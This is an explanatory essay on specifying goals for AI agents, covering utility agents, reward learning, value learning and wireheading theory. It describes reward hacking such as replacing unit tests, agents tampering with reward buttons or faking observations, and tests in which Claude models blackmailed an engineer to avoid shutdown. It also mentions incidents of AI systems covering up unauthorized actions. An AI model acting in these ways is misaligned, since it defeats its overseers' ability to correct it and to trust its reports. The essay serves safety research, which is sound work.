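# Learning a machine's goals instead of writing them down: reward modules, human principals and how each fails

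## Three ways to give a machine a goal

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. Its designers have to give it a way to predict the results of each action and a standard for ranking those results, which is its goal. Better prediction makes an agent more effective at pursuing any goal, including a wrong one, so the choice of goal matters more as agents become more capable. Designers can write the goal out in full, attach a device that scores the agent while it works, or build the agent to infer the goal from people's actions and judgments.

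Suppose a small household robot has a camera, an arm and a battery, and its owner would like the living room tidy by evening. An *outcome* is a way things can turn out, such as the cups being in the dishwasher and the vase intact. Often only the final state of the room matters, but the owner may also care about how the robot got there, such as whether it woke the baby. In that case we judge the whole *history*. A *utility function*, written u, gives every outcome or every history a number for how good it is.

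An action rarely guarantees one outcome, so its *expected utility* is the average of the utilities it might lead to, weighted by probability. Suppose that carrying two cups at once has a 90% chance of a result worth 10 and a 10% chance of a breakage worth −30. Its expected utility is 9 − 3 = 6, so a slower trip with one cup, certain to be worth 8, is the better choice. A *policy* is the agent's full rule for choosing actions in every situation it could meet. The *principal* is the person or people whose wishes the agent ought to serve, here the owner. A *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, and the *reward module* is whatever computes and delivers it, whether a program, a sensor, a trained network, or the owner with a button.

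### Writing the goal down

The most direct method is to put u into code. The robot's designers might award 2 points for each cup in the dishwasher, subtract 30 for each breakage, and have the robot take the action with the highest expected total. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, call this a utility agent. (Wireheading is an agent's interference with the source of its own reward.) The agent picks the action a that maximises

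V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × u(s), summed over all states s,

where B(s | a) is the agent's own probability that a leads to state s. No reward appears anywhere in the formula. The agent predicts rooms, and u ranks them.

Somebody has to write u, and Everitt and Hutter point out that this is hard when the task involves a vague, high-level concept such as making humans happy. They add that the agent evaluates u itself, so u has to take the agent's internal description of the world as its input. If that description sits inside a neural network, the designers may have no idea which of its numbers represent a cup.

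### Scoring the agent as it works

Reinforcement learning avoids both difficulties by moving the goal outside the agent. Sutton and Barto's standard textbook describes this arrangement in its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each step the agent observes a state and acts; one step later it receives a reward and enters a new state. Its goal is to maximize its total reward over the long run. One of the chapter's examples resembles the household robot. It is a machine that collects empty soda cans in an office, with a reward of +1 per can and −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. The machine can learn from these rewards when to search, wait and recharge, without anyone programming those choices in.

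*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* advises designers to use reward to specify what they want achieved, never how to achieve it. A chess program that earned points for capturing pieces might capture pieces and lose the game. The advice rests on the reward hypothesis, the idea that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number the machine receives.

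A sum of rewards is one kind of utility function over histories, with a restricted shape. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) develops a wider class of utility functions for agents of this type, and notes that a sum of rewards can represent a set of preferences only if those preferences satisfy certain axioms. On the question of whose goal the reward expresses, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats the case in which the designer has a separate stream of observations, possibly richer than the agent's, and gives the agent the reward as an extra input. The owner can see the scratch on the piano even if the robot's camera can't, and can lower the robot's reward for it.

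Sutton and Barto always count the computation of reward as part of the environment, even when it happens inside the machine's casing, because it defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it arbitrarily. This is a sensible convention for stating a problem, but it does not physically prevent a machine from tampering with its reward. In a real living room, the reward module might be a sensor on a shelf that a robot could reach with its arm.

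### Keeping several goals in play

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, argued that agents built to maximise reward would often work at cross-purposes to people, and proposed value learning as a general design to replace them. A value learner starts without a settled utility function. It has a pool of candidates and a probability for each one, and it revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. The value of an action is then

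V(a) = Σ P(u | evidence) × (expected u of a), summed over all candidates u.

Suppose the robot finds loose papers on the table. Under one candidate, u₁, the papers are rubbish and binning them is worth 10. Under the other, u₂, they matter to the owner and binning them is worth −50. Stacking them neatly is worth 7 under both. If the robot gives u₁ a probability of 0.8 and u₂ a probability of 0.2, binning has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the robot stacks the papers. If it had maximised only the more probable candidate, u₁, it would have binned them.

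Now the owner walks in and drops a similar sheet into the recycling. Suppose an owner with u₁ would do this nine times in ten, and an owner with u₂ once in ten. By Bayes' rule, the probability of u₁ rises from 0.8 to about 0.97. The expected utility of binning rises to about 8.4, so the robot clears the table.

Dewey's agent also takes into account evidence it does not have yet. As *Value learners and wireheading* explains, the agent scores each possible future history using the probabilities over utility functions that would hold if that history came about. This can make it worthwhile to interrupt the owner with a question. Before the owner walked in, asking "may I throw these out?" and acting on the answer would have been worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7 − 2 = 7.4, if the interruption lowers utility by 2. That is more than stacking the papers would have been worth. *Combining Reward Information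 from Multiple Sources* (2021) describes how such an agent has to balance earning reward now, learning more about what the reward should be, and avoiding actions that close off options it may want later, such as throwing out the papers.

Dewey's proposal leaves a large gap, as his abstract acknowledges. The designers must tell the agent what counts as evidence about the utility function. In the example, this was the "nine times in ten" figure, which had no stated basis. Everitt and Hutter make the requirement precise. For every candidate utility function u, the designers need the probability that a principal with that u would produce a given observation. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the observation is something the principal did, and the agent infers which goal would explain it. In one version of *apprenticeship learning*, the observation is the principal's advice on what the agent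 should do next.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat even a hand-written reward function as evidence about what its designer wants, and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. If the household robot's designers tested it only in rooms without pets, the lack of a penalty for vacuuming up a pet is weak evidence about whether they would object to it.

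The three methods overlap, because one agent can treat a written function as its goal while another treats the same function as evidence about what its goal should be.

### Reward as the goal, reward as evidence

Rewards have this double character too, and I suspect that most confusion about learned goals starts here.

Suppose a robot's owner has a button that sends the robot a reward of 1. The robot's goal could be to receive as many rewards as possible. Or its goal could be to do whatever the owner likes, with each press serving as evidence that the owner liked what it just did. As long as the robot can get a press only by tidying the room, both goals lead to the same behaviour. But if the robot can reach the button, pressing it achieves the first goal as well as a press by the owner would, while doing nothing for the second, because the robot's own press is not evidence of what the owner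 likes.

Everitt and Hutter formalise the first reading as a reinforcement learning agent that maximises Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × r, summed over states s and rewards r. Here B(r | s) is the agent's probability of observing reward r in state s, and r replaces the utility agent's u(s). In their chess example, the utility agent tries to reach winning positions on the board, while a sufficiently intelligent reward maximiser makes its sensors report a win.

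The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx defends the second reading as an account of human and animal motivation. In his talk *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), he says that in the standard theory one number both trains the agent and is its target. He separates these two roles with an analogy from vision. A signal on the retina updates a person's estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree. In the same way, a reward signal would update an agent's estimate of some hidden quantity, and that quantity would be the target. Such an agent has no reason to manufacture reward, because it would only mislead itself. But if the target is healthy eating and the signal tracks sugar, its estimates will never settle on the truth.

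However, Everitt and Hutter also define an agent that uses reward purely as evidence about u, with no further restriction, and show that it values every action exactly as the reward maximiser does. When this agent observes reward r in state s, it discards every candidate for u that does not give s the value r. The remaining candidates all give s the value r, so their average is r, and the agent maximises expected reward.

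This is compatible with de Font-Reaulx's argument because the two agents differ in what they know about the reward signal. De Font-Reaulx's agent recognises a manufactured reward and discounts it, as people discount an optical illusion once they know its cause. Everitt and Hutter's unrestricted agent treats every reward as genuine. Everitt and Hutter agree that an agent with a correct model of how its signal can be corrupted would probably escape the problem, but they fear that such a model is too hard to specify in most settings. Calling reward "evidence" is of little help unless the designers also specify what a faked reward is evidence of.

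### Where current training methods fit

Developers of today's language models mostly use two kinds of reward module. In training on human comparisons, the principals judge which of two outputs is better, and a network called a *reward model* learns to predict their judgements and then supplies the rewards. In training on automatic checks, programmers write the module. *Reward Function Design*, an essay by Steven Byrnes, gives the example of a reward for code that passes its unit tests, which an agent can also get by replacing the tests with a line that always returns "true".

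Training on comparisons does learn something about what people want, but it isn't value learning in Dewey's sense, because the learning takes place in the reward module. In the basic set-up, the model under training receives a single number for each output and keeps no probabilities over what the judges might have meant. A household robot trained this way would have a good imitation of its owner's taste wired to the button, and nothing in the set-up would lead it to ask about the papers.

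Neither kind of module guarantees that the trained network pursues reward. A reward maximiser in a proof pursues reward by definition, but a trained network pursues whatever it learned to pursue in training. In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner makes this objection to the expectation that very capable trained policies will be reward optimisers. His argument concerns a common family of methods that adjust a network directly according to the reward its actions earned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a game level but learned to run to the right. Byrnes gives the human example of the many people who avoid an addictive drug that their own reward circuitry would score highly, because their learned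 values lead them to reject it before trying it.

Højmark and colleagues therefore distinguish two terms. *Reward hacking* is behavior in which a model gets high reward by defeating the purpose of the task. *Reward-seeking* is a disposition to act on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that has learned to mark difficult tests "skip" can hack its reward without considering the grader at all, while a reward-seeking model may behave well if the grader monitors it closely.

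### What each design asks of its designers

Everitt and Hutter compare the designs on whether people can easily steer the agent, whether it avoids wireheading, and what the designers must specify.

A reinforcement learning agent is easy to steer because the principal only has to give reward in proportion to satisfaction, and the designers don't need to specify a utility function. However, it does not avoid wireheading. The utility agent avoids wireheading because reward plays no part in its choices, but it is hard to steer and the designers must specify the whole utility function, u. Whether it avoids wireheading also depends on u, since some utility functions directly favour states in which the agent has deceived itself, a problem the paper discusses in an appendix.

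For value learning, both verdicts are "depends". The designers must supply P(u | observation), the rule that turns evidence into beliefs about the goal. The verdict on wireheading can't be a simple "yes" because of the equivalence with the reward maximiser.

The remaining entry, Everitt and Hutter's own design, gets a yes on both counts. The agent learns u from rewards but may take only actions for which its forecast of the reward matches what it would expect from its beliefs about u. Taping down the owner's button fails this test because the robot would be almost certain of a reward, while its beliefs about the owner's taste make a reward in that room much less likely. The designers have to supply a starting distribution over utility functions that agrees with the agent's other beliefs, and Everitt and Hutter say that how to do this robustly is still an open question. Their proof also covers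 only an agent that acts once and receives one reward. I therefore read the two yeses as describing what a solution should look like.

### Kinds of evidence

Results like these concern ideal maximisers, agents that by definition find the best action under their formula. If the premises hold, the conclusion is certain for any machine that fits the definition, but no theorem about maximisers can show whether a given network fits it. The toy simulation that Everitt and Hutter ran alongside their proof has the same limit. Its reward maximiser chose the state with a falsified reward of 3 every time, but it was a program written to maximise reward in a world of 20 states.

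Experiments on trained networks can address the question of fit. Højmark and colleagues took successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which graders reward a certain coding style and another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers the opposite. They swapped the preferences for the other copy. The copies tended to follow the grader's preference, and this tendency was stronger in versions from later in the run. Because the researchers controlled what the copies had read, they can attribute the difference between the copies to beliefs about the grader. However, the situation was artificial, and the experiment covered only one model's training run.

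Observational studies examine behaviour that nobody set out to produce. The same researchers note that versions of several leading models reason explicitly about what a grader wants, without special prompting. These observations show that the behaviour occurs in systems developers actually build. They are weaker evidence about its causes, because there is no matched copy of the model to compare with and a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down.

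## Arguments that a good utility function cannot be written by hand

An agent that maximises a hand-specified utility function has no other information about what its principal wants, so if the designers forgot something, the agent has no reason to look for it. There are several separate arguments that designers will nearly always forget something, or get something wrong, when a goal covers more than a narrow task. These arguments vary considerably in strength, and some apply equally to goals that a machine has learned.

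### Omitted variables

Suppose the household robot has ten hours a week to divide between x hours of tidying and y hours of looking after the owner's plants, so x + y = 10. The owner's true utility is √x + √y, so each further hour on a job is worth less than the one before. The designers thought only of tidiness and wrote the goal as x.

| Hours tidying (the written goal, x) | Hours on plants (y) | True utility (√x + √y) |
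|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

Up to five hours, the written goal is a good guide, because raising x also raises the owner's utility. Beyond five, each extra hour of tidying harms the owner more through neglected plants than it helps through cleaner floors. The robot still tidies for ten hours, because its goal does not include plants and time spent on them would leave less for tidying.

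The computer scientist Stuart Russell remarked in 2014 that when an objective depends on only k of n variables, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values" (quoted in Soares, 2015, *The Value Learning Problem*). If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

Russell wrote that such harm occurs "often", and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when it is certain. In the paper's model, the state of the world is a list of L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 determines which states s are possible, and C also rises with every attribute, so the attributes compete for the same resources. The person gives a robot a goal that includes only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot then changes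 the world gradually to maximize that goal.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the robot's goal ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower such an attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise one in its goal, so the world would not have settled. This minimum need not be catastrophic. In the plant example it is zero hours, and the owner's utility never falls below 3.16.

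The loss can be unlimited only if the omitted attribute can fall a long way. Let x and y now stand for amounts of tidiness and garden, with x + y ≤ 10 as the constraint and −e^(−x) − e^(−y) as the owner's utility. Here y can be negative, because the robot can pave over the garden for storage, which is worse than neglecting it. When x + y = 10, utility is about −0.01 at x = 5, −1 at x = 10, −7 at x = 12 and −148 at x = 15. The extra tidiness brings the owner almost nothing.

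The second theorem's condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states at least as good as u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition is equivalent to a guarantee about incomplete goals. The guarantee covers any u, however low, any continuous goal that rises with each attribute it mentions, and any attribute the goal omits. If the omitted attribute's minimum is low enough, a robot that maximizes the goal will lower true utility to u or below.

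The condition can fail. If the owner's utility were x + y, the robot could raise x and lower y forever along the line x + y = 10 without changing the owner's utility. Omissions are ruinous when people want a balance of things. This is plausible for most of what people want, but the theorem assumes it about human preferences and does not prove it.

The argument also assumes that the robot pursues its goal as far as it can and that the goal stays fixed. In the table above, a robot that stopped at five hours would have served its owner perfectly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the person can look at the world at regular intervals and give the robot a new goal, naming the attributes that currently matter most at the margin, each round can bring an improvement. Their result assumes that the robot doesn't waste resources, since a wasteful robot could wreck an unmentioned attribute for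 a tiny gain, and the only safe move would be to switch it off at once. It also assumes that the robot doesn't change the world faster than the person can react or obstruct the next update.

Another remedy in the same paper is to forbid the robot from changing any attribute left out of the written goal, so that any gain on that goal is a real gain. However, the robot would then have to hold constant many things that nobody has listed, which is close to the designers' original problem.

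The omitted-variable argument is strong when designers write an incomplete goal once and a powerful optimiser pursues it to the end, but much weaker when designers keep rewriting it.

### Maxima that nobody foresaw

In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training a simple system to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, then building an intelligent machine to maximise the happiness that system recognised. Soares objects that the machine would mostly manufacture huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures that the recogniser would classify as happy. Hibbard acknowledged the flaw in 2012.

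In one sense this is another omitted variable. Nearly every happy-looking thing anyone has seen is a person about two metres tall, whose happiness matters morally. The recogniser's score has no term for size or moral worth, and the count of happy-looking objects is highest when the objects are very small and feel nothing. But a designer would be unlikely to think of adding "and they must be people" until somebody had imagined the animatronics.

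Designers could patch the goal by requiring that the smiles come from real humans, but the machine might then drug everybody. If they banned drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains directly. Soares argues that each patch rules out one method but leaves the machine maximising the number of smiles, so it uses the nearest method still available. He adds that it would be imprudent to build a machine that searches for ways to bring about an outcome people consider bad, even if they expect the search to fail.

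Soares appears to disagree with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about patching because they assume it happens at different times. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy, which amounts to patching at regular intervals, a person sees what the robot has done so far and corrects it before much has gone wrong. Soares's designers have to think of every route beforehand. His pessimism therefore depends on the machine being able to make large, irreversible changes between patches.

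A goal can also have a strange maximum even when nobody has left out anything obvious. Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested in 2007 that curiosity and creativity could come from a drive to find data containing regularities that are new to the agent but quick to learn. An agent can measure this by how much better it becomes at compressing its past observations. Soares points out that an agent could score well more easily by encrypting highly regular data than by doing science. It shows itself the encrypted data, which looks like noise, and then reveals the key. The whole record then compresses to almost nothing, and the agent can start again with a new key.

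Both examples are thought experiments that assume an optimiser strong enough to find the global maximum. A weaker machine, starting from the world as it is, might well find that telling a joke is the easiest way to produce a smile. Soares grants in a footnote that "limited optimization" is a promising avenue.

His paper includes at least one real case, an evolutionary algorithm that Bird and Layzell reported on in 2002. The algorithm had to design an oscillating circuit. In a simulation with all the features its human designers considered relevant, it would have produced an ordinary oscillator. On real hardware, it used the tracks of the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. Even without superintelligence, the search exploited something its designers had not considered relevant. Reinforcement learning experiments have since produced many such cases.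 The oscillator is weaker evidence about patching, because it hurt nobody and an engineer who noticed the trick could have shielded the board and run the search again.

### Complexity and fragility

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a more general reason to expect failures like these. As Soares summarizes it, human values are *complex*, meaning that no simple principle generates all of them, and *fragile*, meaning that getting a single dimension wrong could destroy nearly all the value available. These claims are separate, because a long list of values might tolerate errors well and a simple rule might tolerate none.

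Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, argue that human values are complex by testing simple moral rules. They imagine a "Golem Genie" that will enforce one set of moral principles literally and for ever, across the universe. If told to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with the smallest possible minds, each replaying a single blissful moment. If told to minimise suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. If it is told to satisfy human desires, which are inconsistent and conflict with one another, the easier course might be to rewire people until all they want is to lie on the ground. Rules like those in Isaac Asimov's robot stories conflict with one another or fail to cover some situations.

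This is evidence from intuition. Readers recoil from each outcome, which suggests that they value something the rule omitted. That is good evidence against each individual rule, but the claim that *no* short rule would work is an induction from the failures so far, which go back more than two thousand years. A short principle would count against this claim if people still accepted its consequences after determined critics had looked for the worst ones, but nobody has produced such a principle.

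Fragility is harder to assess, because it depends on what kind of error the designers make. In the earlier example of the robot with ten hours and the owner whose utility is √x + √y, the owner loses 29% of the best attainable utility if the designers leave out the plants. If they include the plants but overrate tidiness by a tenth, writing 1.1√x + √y, the robot spends about 5.5 hours tidying and 4.5 on plants, and the owner loses only 0.1%. Even if they give tidiness double its proper weight, the loss is only 5%.

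So a utility function can have every weight wrong and still do well. The usual examples of fragility involve removing a value entirely, which gives a future with no boredom, say, or no consciousness. Evidence that realistic mistakes are more like wrong weights than deletions would count against the fragility thesis. The animatronics example suggests they are more like deletions, but one example doesn't establish how common each kind of mistake is. Soares sets aside the case for fragility and argues that *if* values are fragile, specifying them by hand is "difficult if not impossible".

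### Goals that refer to things in the world

Even a simple, complete goal can stop working when the agent learns more. Soares credits this problem, called *ontology identification*, to a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc and illustrates it with a machine that has to make diamond.

The programmers score each outcome by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and they write a tool that finds the atoms in the machine's model of the world. Later the machine discovers nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but nothing labelled "atom". The tool finds no carbon, so every outcome scores zero.

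Suppose the machine gives the new physics a probability of 0.999 and the old physics 0.001. Under the new physics all actions tie, so its choice depends entirely on which action is best under the old physics. It therefore keeps acting as if there were indivisible carbon atoms still to be found somewhere.

A physicist could easily describe a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons plus its electrons. It is harder to build a machine that translates its goal in the same way, and does so again whenever its model changes. Soares suspects that the answer involves models with several levels, since people mostly think about diamonds as stones and rarely as lattices of atoms. He considers this direction promising but in need of new ideas.

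In Soares's paper, the programmers train the machine on labelled outcomes. Ontology identification poses the same problem whether the scoring rule comes from a programmer or from examples, because in both cases something has to connect the rule to the agent's changing description of the world. It is therefore a serious obstacle for goal-directed machines in general and gives no particular reason to prefer a learned utility function to a written one.

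### Goals that do not fit a sum of rewards

Designers face a further limit if they write a reward for each state instead of a utility for each whole history. Suppose the robot hangs up the owner's keys every morning and evening, on either the left or right hook. The owner doesn't care which hook it uses as long as it uses the same one both times.

A reward based only on the time of day and the hook cannot express this, because its evening values for "left" and "right" are the same wherever the keys went in the morning. The value for "left" would have to be higher than the value for "right" if the keys went on the left hook that morning, and lower if they went on the right.

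The designers can fix this by including the morning's choice in the description of the evening's state, and a utility function over whole days does not have this problem. The example illustrates the rule that a sum of rewards can represent only preferences that satisfy certain axioms. It shows why designers should be careful about what they count as a state, but of all the arguments here, it is the weakest evidence that people cannot write down what they want.

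### The reply from language models

Nobody can write out a rule for recognising cats either, but engineers can train systems that recognise them well. Soares makes this comparison himself. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel uses it as an objection, asking why machines that can learn to recognise faces and fly helicopters should be unable to learn what people prefer.

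Large language models made this objection much more pressing. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, separates three things that a machine might have:

- an understanding of human values, somewhere inside it;
- an explicit function that people can consult, which rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would;
- a motivation to act on that function.

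Barnett accepts that MIRI's researchers always expected a very capable AI to understand human values. He argues that they also expected it to be hard to build an explicit function that captures those values, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, came close to being one. People could describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get a sensible judgment of it, and it usually did what they meant instead of what they literally said. Barnett concludes that MIRI should now consider alignment somewhat easier than it did before. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that alignment is easy.

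He cites a 2017 talk by Soares as evidence of what MIRI used to think. In it, Soares compared AI to the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods the room because Mickey Mouse told it only to fill a cauldron. He also quotes Yudkowsky's parable about someone who wishes for their mother to be far from the centre of a burning building and has the wish granted literally.

In the discussion under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky replies that he has never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human will approve of. He says the complexity of wishes matters instead when builders try to get a goal into the machine's preferences. They have to do this by methods that nobody understands well, and a complicated goal gives them more to get wrong than a simple one.

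One commenter in the same thread restated the dispute in terms of message length, and Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate. If human values take a very long message to describe, a training process is unlikely to find them by chance. But once a language model exists, the message can be as short as "call the model and ask it what is good". Another participant replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short message, but that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others found the analogy unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the context, whereas a language model could be part of the machine making the decision.

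Barnett also argued that GPT-4 could single out concepts "robustly worth optimizing for" nearly as well as ordinary people can. Soares answered that ordinary people can't do this either, except indirectly and with great care, and that they can't state their values in a form that anyone could plug into a superintelligent optimiser. On this view, a function could match ordinary human judgement and still be a bad target for a powerful optimiser. The animatronics example suggests how this could happen. A language model is a far better judge of happiness than Hibbard's recogniser, but its good record comes from outcomes that people typically ask about, and is little evidence of how well it would judge extreme ones. An optimiser would search for whatever outcome the model rates highest, which could be one that nobody has ever described to it and that it rates wrongly. David Krueger added in the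 discussion that, with the same values, an AI might be safe as a chatbot and unsafe as a robot, because a robot has many more ways to exploit any discrepancy between its values and ours.

Barnett restated his position a year later, and the newer version partly avoids this objection. In the old stories, he writes, designers gave a machine a formal goal and it pursued that goal rigidly to its logical extreme. Language models instead follow instructions in roughly the sense that the user intended, and no separate optimiser searches for the maximum of a written function.

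Barnett has a good case about the history. Soares's 2015 paper has a section titled "Valuable Goals Cannot Be Directly Specified", and it treats both specification and motivation as problems. Barnett's inference about difficulty is weaker. Language models have removed the need to write out common sense by hand, which is real progress on the problem MIRI's parables described. But we learn rather little from it about whether the models' judgements would survive heavy optimisation, or whether a given machine acts on them.

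Soares argues that a machine can work out exactly what its designers intended and still have no motive to do it, unless they built it to have one. Similarly, people know that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they still use contraception. Understanding where a preference came from doesn't commit them to serving its original function.

### Specification in prose

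Developers have since written down values for their models. The best documented case is Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, describe it as a 20,000-word account of the model's values, character and ethical framework that plays a direct role in training. Other developers call such a document a *model spec*.

Such a text is a hand-written specification, but it is not a utility function, because it assigns no numbers to outcomes and relies on words like "honest" and "harm" that a programmer in 2012 would have had to define. The model has already learned what these words mean from its earlier training on human writing. The authors cannot write down the step from the text to the behaviour, so they leave it to training.

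The text of a spec seems to affect a model's values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a model spec, then gave them ordinary alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents discussed.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this kind of training carries over to new situations. Its tests put a Claude model in a fictional dilemma where it could protect itself or further its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. The reasoning of models that chose blackmail supports Soares's distinction, because knowing the relevant concept was not enough to stop them. In one typical excerpt, the model observes that its plan "could be considered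 blackmail", but calls the situation an ethical grey area and goes ahead because the stakes are high.

Averaged over three such tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well only reduced the rate to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also explained its values and reasons reduced it to about 3%, although the examples showed much the same good behaviour.

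A smaller and quite different set of examples, in which the *user* faced the dilemma and Claude gave advice, did just as well. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate after training was 19 times as high.

Training on prose alone, using documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefit of training on constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

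These are controlled comparisons, so the training data very probably caused the improvement. They show that a text about values can change a model's behavior, and not only its understanding of the text, in situations the text never mentions. But a 19% blackmail rate is high, and the tests cover a handful of invented scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues also found that training directly on scenarios like the test ones improved the test scores but not the results on separate audits, so a model can score well without behaving better elsewhere. They also found that models answer differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and that this difference persisted in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. They do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training environments that reward cheating.

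Seven months later, another team at the same company was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions real incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked people's computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions.

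The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues report which of their methods carried over best on a particular set of tests, after several others had done worse, while Lindsey describes how such training usually turns out. Still, the incidents count against the more comfortable reading of Barnett's restatement. Chatbots that do what people mean were good evidence about chatbots, but in 2026 developers were running agents with far more freedom to act. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) had already said that most current models seemed "pretty well aligned" while remaining very worried about future ones.

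## Theory of agents that maximise the output of a reward module

People can often recognise a good result that they couldn't define. The household robot's owner may have no rule for what makes a room tidy, but can look at a room and decide whether to press the reward button, even if nobody had thought of arranging the furniture that way. Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, describes the extreme case in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Someone sits at a computer and reports how happy they are with the state of the world, and a machine tries to make the world better by that person's standards.

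The difficulty is that the report is itself an event in the world, and a capable agent may find several ways to cause it.

### Reward as the final goal

The standard theoretical model of such an agent is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that Marcus Hutter developed and that no real computer could run. At each step it receives an observation, one part of which is a reward. Having seen the history h, it chooses the action a that maximises

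V(a) = Σ P(future | h, a) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ), summed over all possible futures.

Here r₁ to rₘ are the rewards of the next m steps, and the agent assumes it will choose its later actions by the same rule. The probabilities come from all the computer programs that would have produced the observations so far. A program n bits long has weight 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more.

The agent chooses between possible futures only by their rewards. Suppose the household robot has 100 steps left and earns an average of 0.7 per step by tidying, or 70 in all. It could instead spend five steps taping down the owner's button. If the owner doesn't notice, the robot collects a reward of 1 on each of the remaining 95 steps. If the owner notices, they switch the robot off and it gets no more reward. With a 90% chance of success, taping has an expected total reward of 85.5, so the robot tapes the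 button. It would keep tidying only if its chance of success were below about 74%.

Dewey argues in *Learning What to Value* that cases like this follow from the rule itself. The agent's final goal is reward, and what people want is at most a means to it. Designers can arrange the environment so that serving people is the best way to get reward, but they have to keep it that way as the agent improves. In the example, a cleverer robot with a better hiding place for the tape crosses the 74% threshold even though its goal and the owner's vigilance haven't changed.

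Dewey contrasts the reward maximiser with an agent that has a fixed utility function U over its whole history of actions and observations. The rule is the same, except that U(history) replaces the sum of rewards. Suppose U counts the cups that the robot sees itself put away, and the robot considers rewriting U so that an empty room scores 1,000. It judges this plan with its current U. If it rewrites U and then sits idle, it puts away no cups, so the plan scores zero. Leaving U alone scores 30, because the robot then puts away 30 cups. The robot therefore has no reason to rewrite U.

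### The delusion box

A fixed function can still receive false information. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this with an imaginary device, called a delusion box, that sits between an agent and the world. The agent can program the box to change observations before they arrive. The paper considers four agents that use the same planning rule but get utility from different things.

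| Agent | What gives it utility | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The reward in its input | Yes. It replaces every reward with 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observing that it has reached a goal, with the value halving for each step of delay | Yes, if the box can show success sooner than real work could |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next input correctly | Yes. It makes the box produce a sequence that is easy to predict |
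| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible explanations of what it observes | Not consistently, because its own fabrications teach it little about the world |

The agents can choose to use the box without being certain that it exists. Let P be the probability the reinforcement learner assigns to there being a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects from honest work. Trying the box is worth at least P per step, while not trying it is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), since no reward exceeds 1. The agent must therefore use the box once P exceeds 1 / (2 − r̄), which is two-thirds when r̄ is 0.5. A much lower probability can be enough for the goal-seeker. If real work takes ten steps and a convincing sequence of false observations takes three, any probability above 1/128 is enough.

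The goal-seeking agent shows a weakness in Dewey's alternative. It receives no reward, and because its utility function is fixed, it has no reason to change that function. But the function depends only on the agent's observations, which are still unprotected, so the agent fakes them.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable design for a generally intelligent machine. That follows only if self-deception is the main worry, because a knowledge-seeking household robot might break the vase to see what happens.

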